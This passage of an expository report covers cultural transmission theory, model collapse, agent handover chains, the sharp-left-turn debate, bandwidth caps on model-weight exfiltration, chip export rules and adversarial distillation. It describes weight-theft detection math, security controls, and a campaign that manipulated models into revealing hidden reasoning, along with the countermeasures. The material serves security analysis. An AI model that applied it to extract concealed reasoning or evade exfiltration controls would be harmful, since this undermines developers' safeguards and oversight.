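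Hunter-gatherer societies may have had something like this intermediate structure, with small camps that exchanged members and visitors. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (2022) cites a study of the BaYaka of central Africa in which people used 32 medicinal plants but no individual knew all of them.

Discoveries also have to spread between groups more slowly than the groups make new ones. Otherwise, everyone ends up on the same path before there is anything to combine. This happened in two of Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups. Their pairs started on different paths, but after the first visits the less successful pairs switched to the better path, and neither group found both A3 and B3.

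## Chains of learners and the comparison with human history

A learner who receives an incomplete lesson fills the gaps by guessing. If every learner in a chain guesses in the same direction, the guesses accumulate, and the chain's knowledge moves towards whatever its members find easiest to believe. Researchers call this iterated learning, and the linguist Simon Kirby introduced a formal model of it in 2001. The first learner receives examples of a language, forms a hypothesis about it and produces new examples. Each later learner does the same, using only the examples produced by the learner before it.

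### Drift towards the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up. Each of their learners starts with a prior, which is a probability for every hypothesis before any evidence. After receiving the data d, the learner gives each hypothesis h the posterior probability

P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h)/P(d),

and then picks a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities.

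Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. Each learner passes on one observation, which points to the learner's own hypothesis 90 per cent of the time. A learner whose observation points to B gives A a posterior of

(0.8 × 0.1)/(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31.

If the observation points to A, the posterior for A is 0.97. A learner whose teacher holds B therefore adopts A with probability 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.97, or about 0.37. If the teacher holds A, the probability is 0.91. When a share x of one generation holds A, the share in the next is

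x′ = 0.37(1 − x) + 0.91x.

If everyone starts with B, the share holding A goes from 0 to 37, 57, 68 and 74 per cent, and approaches the prior of 80 per cent. The prior influences every generation, while the original evidence for B enters the chain only once. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the shares also approach the prior with any number of hypotheses, as long as errors or ambiguous data let learners move between them. If the observations in this example were never wrong, everyone would continue to hold B.

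A wider channel slows the drift without changing where it ends:

| Observations per generation | Share holding A after one generation | After two | Generations to reach 79% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 57% | 7 |
| 3 | 11% | 20% | 31 |
| 5 | 3% | 6% | 106 |

The end point does depend on the channel if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking at random. With one observation that is 90 per cent reliable, such learners believe whatever they see, and the chain ends up split evenly between A and B despite the prior. At 75 per cent reliability, the prior outweighs the observation and everyone holds A after a single generation, so a noisier channel can turn a moderate bias into unanimity. Psychologists use such chains to measure people's priors, and others have applied the method to language models, which may behave either way. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*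 (2025) distinguishes models that choose randomly from models that choose deterministically, and the sampling result need not hold for the deterministic ones.

For Griffiths and Kalish, a prior includes everything that makes a hypothesis easier to learn, such as limited memory or experience from other subjects, so it is not necessarily inborn. A language model's prior would include whatever it learned while training on human text.

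### Languages that fit through the channel

Kirby and others first studied iterated learning to explain why human languages have so much structure. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* describes simulations that began with random pairings of signals and meanings. Each learner saw only some of the pairs and had to invent the rest. Over generations, the languages became compositional, with parts of a signal standing for parts of its meaning.

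Kirby and colleagues tried this with people in 2008. As *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* explains, they assigned random strings of letters to 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three movements. Each participant studied the language and then typed strings for a selection of pictures, and the next participant studied those strings. A learner must memorise 27 separate strings to know the random language, but only nine parts, three for each feature, to know a compositional one. A learner who has seen every part can also name pictures that never came up. The review *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* argues that changes last if later learners can pick them up, and that languages should therefore become steadily easier to learn.

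However, the easiest language to learn has one word for everything. In later work by Kirby and colleagues, languages that people only learned and passed on degenerated in this way, while those that people also used to communicate became compositional. A narrow channel favours simple lessons, and these stay useful only if something else in the process rewards usefulness.

Small neural networks show a similar effect. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes chains of 300 generations, each made up of ten networks that learned words for quantities. Monotone words such as "most" remain true of a group when more of its members fit the description, whereas "exactly three" may not. Single networks were only biased towards learning monotone words, but the chains magnified this bias. The chains started with random words and, at some settings of training time and the amount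 of its parent's language each network saw, consistently evolved monotone ones.

### Model collapse

Language models can degrade when developers train each generation on text from the last, an effect called model collapse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe how common patterns replace rare ones and the outputs grow more alike. In a simple mathematical model with no human data, a word that fails to appear in one generation's text can't come back, so words drop out until only one remains. Each word's chance of being the last one equals its original probability.

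Keeping the original data can prevent this. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a new sample that it draws using the previous generation's estimate, and each sample adds an independent error with variance v. After t generations, the variance has grown to tv. If each generation instead uses all the samples so far, including the original, the newest one makes up only 1/t of the data. The variance is then

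v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds 1.65v. After 100 generations, the typical error is ten times that of a single sample in the first case and less than 1.3 times in the second.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, cite 2024 work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that reported this protective effect in AI models. Xie and Hu are more cautious, reporting that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that the share of real data has to stay high enough to prevent it. Some of this disagreement may come from how collapse is defined, since Guo and colleagues cite a count of eight definitions.

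Guo and colleagues also tested whether collapse follows the theory of iterated learning. They used LLaMA-2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained the original base model on them to produce the next generation. The base model therefore acted as the shared prior, and only text passed down the chain.

Rare features disappeared first. Among 50 types of sentence construction, the rarest quarter kept 32 per cent of their original diversity, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. English irregular verb forms declined by 43 per cent. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, but "went" was still correct 94 per cent of the time after ten generations.

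Guo and colleagues measured how consistently similar meanings received similar sentence structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With a tenth as many passages, it peaked in the first or second generation, so a narrower channel sped up the drift. Keeping a random 70 per cent of the passages made no clear difference, and the score still fell to 0.33. When they kept the 70 per cent that a larger model graded best at conveying information, the score was 0.48 after ten generations. The grader may have helped partly by bringing in knowledge from outside the chain, much as original data would.

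Model collapse is therefore a poor safeguard against distillation between companies. A rival that trains on another company's outputs adds only one link to the chain, and it can mix in human text and discard bad examples. DeepSeek discarded bad examples when it filtered R1's solutions for correctness.

### Chains of agents

Artificial agents can also learn from predecessors by watching them. In 2022, DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train agents that followed an expert through a simulated landscape, visited targets in the right order and repeated the route after the expert had gone. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) extended this to several generations. Its agents could learn from their predecessors but also explored for themselves, and eventually outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime.

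Language models that pass on only short notes do worse than a single long-lived agent. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested six models in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one world, the agent had to discover that two of the four lamps showed the correct settings for two dials, and that pressing one button started a countdown. The layout changed in every game, or "life", so only knowledge of the rules was useful to the next player. An agent could earn up to five marks per life.

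A single agent played eight lives and remembered them all. In the chain, eight agents played one life each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. Every model learned less in the chain. For most models, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had in its fourth life. The chain was still improving at the end, so the short notes slowed learning but did not stop it.

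The length of the notes was not the main problem, because the designers had described all the rules of each world in 300 characters or fewer. Agents that received the designers' notes scored at least 4.61 marks on average. To find out where the knowledge went, Liu changed what the writers of the notes could read and what the next agents received. These are average marks for GPT-6.1 Sol over the last four lives, in the ten worlds where its chain had fallen furthest behind:

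| What each new agent received | Marks out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the full record of all lives | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Nothing new, because one agent played every life | 4.24 |

A new agent that received the full record did as well as the agent that had lived through it, so replacing the agent didn't itself reduce performance. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. An agent often couldn't work out a rule from one life and left out observations whose importance it didn't recognise, so its successor couldn't combine them with its own. Because Liu selected the worlds with the largest losses, these figures exaggerate the typical effect. Over all 56 worlds, the chain scored 3.77, the chain whose writers had the full record scored 4.16, and the single agent scored 4.41.

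In GPT-6.1 Sol's notes, the loss and rediscovery of facts eventually balanced out. When one note stated a fact correctly, the next did too 89 per cent of the time. When a fact was missing from one note, it appeared in the next 14 per cent of the time. If these rates stayed constant, and ignoring the few false statements, the share of facts in the notes would settle at 56 per cent, the solution to x = 0.89x + 0.14(1 − x). The actual share rose from 30 per cent after the first life to 50 per cent by the fifth and stayed there.

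A cap on message length would therefore hold agents back most on problems that take several attempts to understand. GPT-6.1 Sol's chain scored almost as well as the single agent in worlds that the single agent solved within two lives. In the ten worlds where the chain lost the most, allowing notes of 1,500 characters instead of 300 raised its score from 1.65 to 3.83, while asking for better-organised notes without raising the limit hardly helped. A developer could get around the cap by archiving what the agents did and letting each note's writer read the archive.

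People may lose less in such chains. Liu's design follows a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of people passed on messages about unfamiliar video games. The chains did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. But those players did not face a new layout each time, so the results are hard to compare.

### Did human abilities take off because a channel opened?

Human abilities grew enormously in a period when human brains changed little. Some AI researchers, notably Nate Soares, expect something similar from AI, which they call a "sharp left turn". In this scenario, an AI system's abilities suddenly become much more general, and the methods that had kept its behaviour acceptable stop working. If human abilities grew because a wider channel opened between generations, a narrow channel between AI systems might prevent a similar jump.

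Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that explanation of human history but denies that it applies to AI. Nearly all of what an animal learns dies with it, so a species improves mainly through small changes in its genes. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, in which evolution takes one step. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learned entered their culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

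Evolution wasted almost all the learning that brains did until culture began to save some of it. Pope argues that AI developers avoid this waste by putting most of their computing into one large training run and keeping the result. New models often start from random weights, which discards earlier work, but each leading model has used far more computing than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only 11 per cent as much as the newest, so reusing everything they learned could not produce a jump like the human one. The saving would be larger if computing grew more slowly, but still far below a factor of 100,000.

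In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit disputes this account of human history, arguing that many animals already pass on information outside their genes. Young animals imitate their parents, for example, and beavers inherit dams. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when a monkey acts and when it sees the same action, which suggests a wide channel for imitation. If the capacity to pass on information was all that was missing, it is odd that no other species advanced as humans did.

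Kulveit proposes that culture was a new search process. Ideas competed and combined across many brains at once, outlived the people who held them, and led to discoveries such as fire and specialised work. A small piece of content could have started this process without any increase in capacity. In Kulveit's deliberately fanciful example, an ancestor can cast a useful spell by repeating exactly the right 128 bits. A message that small, like TinyLoRA's 13 trained numbers, would fit within any practical bandwidth limit.

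Pope replied that the channels of other animals are full, so each generation gets the same fixed advantage over what its genes provide, whereas human culture can pass on more and more. A commenter on Kulveit's post supported this by claiming, without a source, that Neanderthal stone tools did not improve in 500,000 years. Another pointed out that *Homo sapiens* also progressed slowly for most of its history, and that farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, looks more like the turning point. That timing is hard to explain if language alone opened the channel.

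The two accounts differ less than they seem to. In Enquist and colleagues' model, a trait spreads only when fidelity times the number of teachers exceeds one. A small improvement in a channel can therefore preserve knowledge that would otherwise keep dying out, and a search like the one Kulveit describes can begin only once discoveries last long enough to build on. Pope also allows that many other conditions may have been necessary. It is still unclear whether AI has similar thresholds left to cross, and knowing the size of its channels doesn't settle the question.

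Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety and neuroscience, thinks that Pope describes only part of how knowledge grows. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, an essay from January 2025, Byrnes lists three ingredients: producing and transmitting ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. A computer can check each proof in formal mathematics, but it can't check business or military strategy in the same way, so progress in those fields depends much more on judgement.

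Byrnes wrote that publicly available models did not yet combine all three ingredients to any significant degree, because they could build on their own corrections only within a single conversation or during training. That description is out of date, since the agents in *Gym-Anything* condensed their notes into lessons that later agents used, and other agents now share tested skill files. If Byrnes is right about what matters, limiting transmission restricts only one of the three ingredients. A group of AI systems with good judgement could rebuild much of what it didn't receive.

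Language models train on a large share of everything people have written, so they start with most of what human culture has accumulated. A narrow channel between AI systems would affect only what they learn beyond that, so it would not return them to the position of animals before culture.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Human knowledge has to be taught continually because the people who hold it die. A file of model weights can be kept indefinitely and copied exactly, so the thresholds for human culture don't apply to anything a developer has saved. If a chain of students loses a skill, the developer can go back to the version that had it. A rival also needs to train a successful student model only once, because it can then copy that model as often as it likes.

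Repeated queries can make up for unreliable teaching. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of getting a point across, 44 independent answers raise the chance to 99 per cent. Enquist and colleagues found that repetition could not preserve a tradition, because a learner may keep asking someone who lacks the trait. An AI developer can avoid this by testing a teacher first, and can then query it millions of times. However, repetition corrects only random errors, so it won't reveal reasoning traces that a company hides. A strict limit on queries would put a student model in a position closer to a human learner's.

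A human apprenticeship can take years, but an AI developer can also train many students and keep the best one. If only one attempt in 150 produces a student better than its teacher, a developer who makes 500 independent attempts has a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. In Henrich's model, such lucky results require a large population, but here one company can produce them alone. The developer needs a reliable test to recognise the best student, and such tests exist for mathematics and programming. Skills that are hard to score, like running a long project well, may spread more slowly, as they do among people.

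Rediscovery matters more for AI than it did for isolated human groups, which could reinvent a technique and then lose it again. An AI developer can reproduce many abilities without a teacher model and then keep them. For example, the model that DeepSeek trained by trial and error alone learned much of the skill needed for the AIME problems, though it scored well below the student model that learned from R1. In such cases, closing a channel mainly means that a rival needs more time and computing.

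In their theory of iterated learning, Griffiths and Kalish assume that every learner has the same prior. This is roughly true of AI students that share a base model, but less true of people. These AI students tend to err in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't average the errors out. Isolation may also help them less than it helped the partly connected human students in Derex and Boyd's experiment, because groups with identical habits could all start with the same approach.

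A shared prior could also weaken dispositions that developers have trained into a model. Suppose A is a base model's usual behaviour and B is the more careful behaviour its developer trained into it. If each generation starts from the base model and learns only from a small amount of its predecessor's text, B should fade, as it does in the two-hypothesis example. So would a harmful disposition that the base model lacks. More text would slow both losses, and subliminal learning might strengthen a trait that the visible text hardly conveys. Xie and Hu suggest future research on whether traits survive repeated distillation. A narrow channel could therefore remove good behaviour as easily as bad, unless the developer tests every generation for the behaviour it wants.

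## Limits on network links and on chips

Companies and governments have already limited, in bits per second, some of the links that carry AI systems' knowledge. Anthropic restricts the traffic leaving the systems that store its model weights. For about a year from October 2022, the United States decided which chips companies could sell to China without a licence partly by how fast the chips could exchange data. Neither was trying to stop one model from teaching another, since Anthropic wanted to prevent theft and the US government wanted to hold back the training of advanced models.

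### Caps on outgoing traffic

Anyone who steals a complete model has to move a very large file, so a defender can work out a safe speed limit from how long it takes to notice an intruder. If security staff expect to detect a theft within 30 days, a 2-terabyte file is safe as long as outgoing traffic stays below

16 trillion bits / 2.6 million seconds ≈ 6 megabits per second.

A model's size helps protect it from theft, because a thief must either send the data faster than usual, which may set off an alarm, or send it slowly, which gives the defender weeks to respond.

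Anthropic adopted such a cap in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections in its safety policy. It applied them as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, most of which follow established practice. The exception is "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft.

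Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limit so low that even an attacker with extensive access would find it very difficult to remove the weights before somebody noticed. It gave no figure for the limit, and the word "preliminary" suggests that the 2025 version fell short of this goal. Introducing the limit had already been useful because the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. In its longer report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic says it may one day have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world, and that the limit is a step towards this.

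The cap works alongside limits on who can reach the weights. An Anthropic employee who needs access has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person. Anthropic designed the ASL-3 protections against criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, among others, but did not claim they would stop sophisticated insiders or attackers working for a nation state.

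RAND, an American research organisation, published a longer study of the problem in 2024, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to RAND's summary, steps that developers could take immediately include reducing the number of people with access to the weights, setting up programmes against insider threats and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks.

Caps on traffic protect large files much better than they protect compact knowledge, such as a better way to train a model. A later report, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, covers this kind of knowledge. Some of these insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. They are spread across documents, devices and people's memories, so a developer can't gather them on one guarded server as it can with weights. RAND therefore recommends compartmentalisation, so that few people or systems hold a complete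 insight. A rival who learned such a method would still need the chips and data to use it, but might not need to steal the weights.

### The 600-gigabyte threshold

Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers divide them among many. The chips have to exchange intermediate results throughout training, and a chip waiting for data does no useful work. Slower links should therefore make a large group of chips less effective without changing how fast any one of them calculates.

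The US government built this idea into its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip had both a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second and a performance score of at least 4,800. The transfer rate included all inputs and outputs in both directions, except links to the chip's working memory. The score was the number of bits in each operation multiplied by the trillions of operations per second, so a chip that performed 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scored exactly 4,800.

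A chip had to meet both conditions to fall under this entry, so a manufacturer could sell an extremely fast chip without a licence if it slowed the links. Nvidia did this with the H800, a version of its H100 for the Chinese market. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that Nvidia cut the speed of NVLink, the connection between chips in the same machine, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with the rules. Nvidia also reduced the chip's performance on 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for training language models.

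The 400 gigabytes are the total for both directions. Each direction carries 200, of which DeepSeek could use about 160 in practice.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on slower links

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the base model for R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a design that needs a lot of communication between chips. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight machines, so tokens had to travel to the right experts and back. Without optimization, this communication would have taken about as long as the calculations.

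To work around the limit, the engineers avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits individual calculations among chips and needs very fast links. They also wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds batches of data into the chain of chips from both ends. While a chip calculates with one batch, data from another is in transit, so communication adds almost no time.

DeepSeek then reduced the traffic between machines. InfiniBand connects the machines and gives each chip about 50 gigabytes per second, much less than NVLink even on an H800. If a token's eight experts were on eight machines, it would cross InfiniBand eight times, so DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four machines. A token crosses once to each machine, and NVLink then passes it to the chips that hold its experts. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit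 ones, which halved that part of the traffic again.

DeepSeek assigned 20 of each H800's 132 processing units, or 15 per cent, to moving data. The export rule accounted for only some of this use. Much of the work was handling the slow connections between machines, which DeepSeek would also have faced with H100s.

The resulting training run was very efficient. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on 2,048 chips, so the full 14.8 trillion tokens took about 54 days. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model did better than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most tasks, scoring 61.6 per cent against 49.0 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, for example. The slower links did not keep DeepSeek from training a leading model, but how much they lengthened training is unknown, because nobody has trained V3 on H100s for comparison.

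DeepSeek already had experience with slow links. Clark reported in *Import AI 384* that the company had built a cluster of 10,000 older A100 chips connected by PCIe, an ordinary and much slower link inside computers. DeepSeek said the system reached about 83 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's standard A100 machines at 60 per cent of the cost. That comparison used matrix multiplication, which tests the chips more than the links, but it suggests why a company might accept slower connections even without an export rule.

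Link speed may matter more when a finished model writes text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates an upper limit for a model like V3, with one expert per chip and 32 tokens processed at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, including one that every token uses, and its roughly 7,000 numbers take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Over a link of 50 gigabytes per second, one layer's traffic takes

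3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 billion ≈ 121 microseconds.

The system alternates between two batches, which doubles the time, and the model has 61 layers, so each new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds. That limits output to 67 tokens per second. With links running at 900 gigabytes per second, the limit would be about 1,200. These figures are theoretical and leave out most other delays. But reinforcement learning requires a model to write enormous numbers of attempts, so slow links could hold back that stage of training more than they held back V3's original training.

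### Why the government dropped the threshold

The United States removed the link-speed test a year after introducing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the original limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. In one reply to public comments, the agency said it had kept the link-speed test, but the revised conditions don't include it. The agency's public summary, *BIS updated public information page on export controls imposed on advanced computing* (2022, updated 2023), confirms that it removed "interconnect bandwidth".

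Under the new rule, a chip could need a licence because of its performance score alone, whatever the speed of its links. The strictest category covered data-centre chips with a score of at least 4,800. It also covered those with a score of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with three smaller ones that scored 1,600 each. A second category, for somewhat less powerful chips, allowed sales to China if the seller notified the government first and the government did not object.

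The change took effect in November 2023, but Chinese companies could keep the H800s they already had. DeepSeek published V3 more than a year later.

The first threshold was also probably too high to show much about limits on links in general. Going from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second cuts bandwidth by a factor of 2.25, and DeepSeek's engineers could keep the remaining communication from causing delays by running it during calculation. A cut by a factor of 100 would have been much harder to absorb within one cluster, but developers can use a different method between clusters that needs far less communication.

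### Training across distant sites

When several groups of chips train copies of the same model on different data, they normally combine their weight changes after every step. This is the sharing that Hinton describes, and for a large model it requires very fast links. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, makes the exchanges much less frequent:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, w.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own data, without contacting the others. H can be several hundred.
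3. Site i calculates the total change in its weights, Δᵢ, and sends it to the other sites.
4. All sites apply the average change and start the next round with identical weights.

If H is 500, each site sends one number per weight instead of 500. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries part of the changes from previous rounds into the next, so the actual step differs slightly from the plain average.

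The saving reduces accuracy because the copies drift apart as they train separately, and the average of two very different sets of weights may work worse than either. A higher H reduces traffic but gives the copies longer to drift.

Another approach makes each exchange smaller instead of less frequent. Clark describes a 2024 test in which the company Nous Research used one such method, DisTrO, to train a model with 1.2 billion weights on 105 billion tokens. The method cut the required bandwidth by a factor of 857, and the model did as well as one trained in the usual way, and slightly better on some tests. At 16 bits per weight, a full set of changes to the weights takes up 2.4 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit connection sends in a little over three minutes. With 857 times less data, sending it takes about a fifth of a second. Clark thought at the time that the method could turn out to be either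 a big deal or nothing much. The test model was also hundreds of times smaller than V3.

By 2026, developers were also running reinforcement learning over long distances. PULSE and Cursor did this by sending only the differences between versions of the model's weights. In both cases, the training machines sent the new weights out to other machines, which is easier than combining changes from several sites.

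V3's published figures give a rough idea of the link that joint training of a large model would need. Its batches contained about 63 million tokens for most of the run, so the 2,048 chips took about 20 seconds per step. Suppose two sites, each with a cluster like DeepSeek's, trained such a model together. If each weight change takes b bits, a step takes t seconds and a model has P weights, each site has to send

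P × b / (H × t)

bits per second on average.

| Steps between exchanges | Bits per weight change | Average speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 540 gigabits/s |
| 100 | 16 | 5.4 gigabits/s |
| 500 | 16 | 1.1 gigabits/s |
| 500 | 4 | 0.27 gigabits/s |

The 2022 export threshold was 600 gigabytes (4,800 gigabits) per second for a single chip. With 500 steps between exchanges, an entire site could manage with less than a four-thousandth of that. By this calculation, the data would fit through the link, but a test on a model with 1.2 billion weights can't settle whether a model as large as V3 would learn equally well with such rare exchanges.

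If governments agreed to limit the links between computing clusters, they would have to set the limit very low. A cap of 100 gigabits per second would prevent two clusters from combining their model updates after every training step, but would hardly affect them if they did so every 100 steps. A cap well below 1 gigabit per second would make even that difficult, but many offices have faster connections, and data centres need them for ordinary work. Nor would a cap on links restrict a developer with enough chips in one place. An agreement to restrict large training runs would also have to count chips, much as the United States moved from link speed to chip performance in its export rule.

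### Theft, joint training and teaching

The same cap affects the three ways of using a link very differently, as the table shows for a model of V3's size. The joint training figures are based on an exchange every 500 steps at 16 bits per weight, or about 470 exchanges over the full run. The teaching figures are based on the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train R1's students.

| Use of the link | Data to send | Time at 6 megabits/s | Time at 1 gigabit/s |
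|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 630 terabytes | 27 years | 58 days |
| Copying the weights once, at 8 bits each | 671 gigabytes | 10 days | 1.5 hours |
| Teaching a student | 9.2 gigabytes | 3.4 hours | 74 seconds |

Joint training is the easiest to stop because the sites have to exchange so much data repeatedly. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the changes would take about as long as the 54 days of training, so the link could just about keep up. At 6 megabits per second, it would take far too long. Stealing the weights requires only one transfer, which a cap can delay by days or weeks. The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft in time and intervenes.

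A developer may have to choose between these protections and its own convenience. A site that takes part in joint training has to send more than a terabyte every few hours, so its total outgoing traffic can't be capped at a few megabits per second. The developer would have to treat the distant sites and the link between them as one secure environment and cap the traffic leaving that environment.

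Neither kind of limit affects teaching much. Even under the tightest of these caps, the examples could be sent in an afternoon, and a company that sells access to its model sends out text like this every day. Slowing the links between chips would also have little effect, because a student with a few billion weights can be trained on one machine or a handful of them. The export rule's limits on the chips themselves could make it more expensive to train a large student, but training one still takes far less computing than training its teacher.

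## Limits on what a model's outputs reveal

Because limits on network links hardly affect distillation, a company that wants to keep rivals from learning from its model has to change what the model's outputs contain or who can buy them. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened limits on outputs or access in 2026 in response to adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another company's outputs without permission. *Adversarial Distillation*, a briefing from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that the copy may have the original's abilities but not its safeguards. For example, a model may help defenders find software weaknesses and refuse to help attackers, but a model trained only on its solutions gets no examples of the refusals.

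### What providers hold back

Many commercial services withhold logits, but a reasoning model's traces are more valuable to anyone trying to copy the model. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a post from September 2026, a trace can reveal information missing from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities. OpenAI therefore shows customers only a summary.

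Customers can sometimes get the full trace anyway. In the summer of 2026, a group manipulated OpenAI's models into writing out hidden reasoning as readable text, without breaking the encryption that protects it. OpenAI described its defences that November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, and a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), covers them in detail. The company trained its models to recognise and refuse requests for their reasoning. Classifiers, separate models that judge text, check each request and response, including any data the main model sends to outside tools. GPT-6.2 also ties each trace to the conversation that produced it, and the system discards the trace if anyone edits an earlier message.

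*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article by 许, reports that Anthropic took similar steps. Anthropic's API lets customers' own programs send requests to its models. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the history of a conversation with two of the newest models. Older Claude models can't read the newer models' traces. Anthropic lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that its safeguards block.

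A usage limit on each account does little by itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Spread across 20,000 accounts, the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train R1's student models would come to 40 per account, too few for any practical limit to block. Companies therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which distillers had exploited most often.

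OpenAI also changed its terms of use. Since 20 November 2026, customers may not use its models or their outputs to write, grade or select training data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. Companies that resell direct access need approval in advance.

### Students trained on summaries

OpenAI tested how much a student model loses when it trains on summaries instead of full traces. The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. Two students started from the same model, and one trained on the summaries that customers can read while the other trained on the exact traces. Both then received light reinforcement learning and took two security tests, including ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers.

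The scores below are percentages. The budget is the amount of text a student could write while reasoning, in tokens weighted by type.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Budget | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before | About 520,000 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | About 520,000 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
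| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

With plenty of room to reason, the student with full traces did better on both tests, before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that protecting traces limits the transfer of abilities, even when the traces come from permitted, defensive work. It plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

The same figures also show that a rival could use reinforcement learning to make up for missing traces. After it, the student trained on summaries scored 26.2 and 30.6 per cent, well above what the student trained on full traces had scored without it. On SEC-bench Pro, the student with full traces scored nearly nine times as high as the other before reinforcement learning, but only a quarter higher afterwards. With the small budget of 16,000 tokens, the student with summaries scored higher, perhaps because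 full traces teach a style of reasoning that is too long to fit. A rival that needs short, cheap answers might therefore lose nothing by training on summaries.

Anthropic ran a similar comparison in ordinary programming. 许 reports that a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8 per cent.

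Both companies sell the models they are protecting, so independent evidence is useful. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) used two published teacher models whose traces anyone can read, and kept about 283,000 correct traces from each. Other models shortened these traces to between 9 and 21 per cent of their original length. The study then trained student models with 0.8 to 20 billion weights on either the full or the shortened traces, and tested them on questions in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge.

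Full traces gave the best result in every configuration, but the differences were modest. Across all configurations, students trained on traces shortened by a factor of 5 to 12 kept 89 to 96 per cent of the accuracy that full traces gave. A student with 9 billion weights, for example, scored 86.6 per cent with full traces and 83.4 or 81.7 per cent with shortened ones, depending on which model shortened them.

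Removing the reasoning altogether did more damage. With adapters, the more stable form of training, the 9-billion-weight student scored 86.2 per cent on full traces but 78.1 on answers alone, and the smallest student fell from 52.8 to 39.0. When Griot and colleagues trained all the weights on bare answers, some students broke down completely and produced endless or nearly empty responses.

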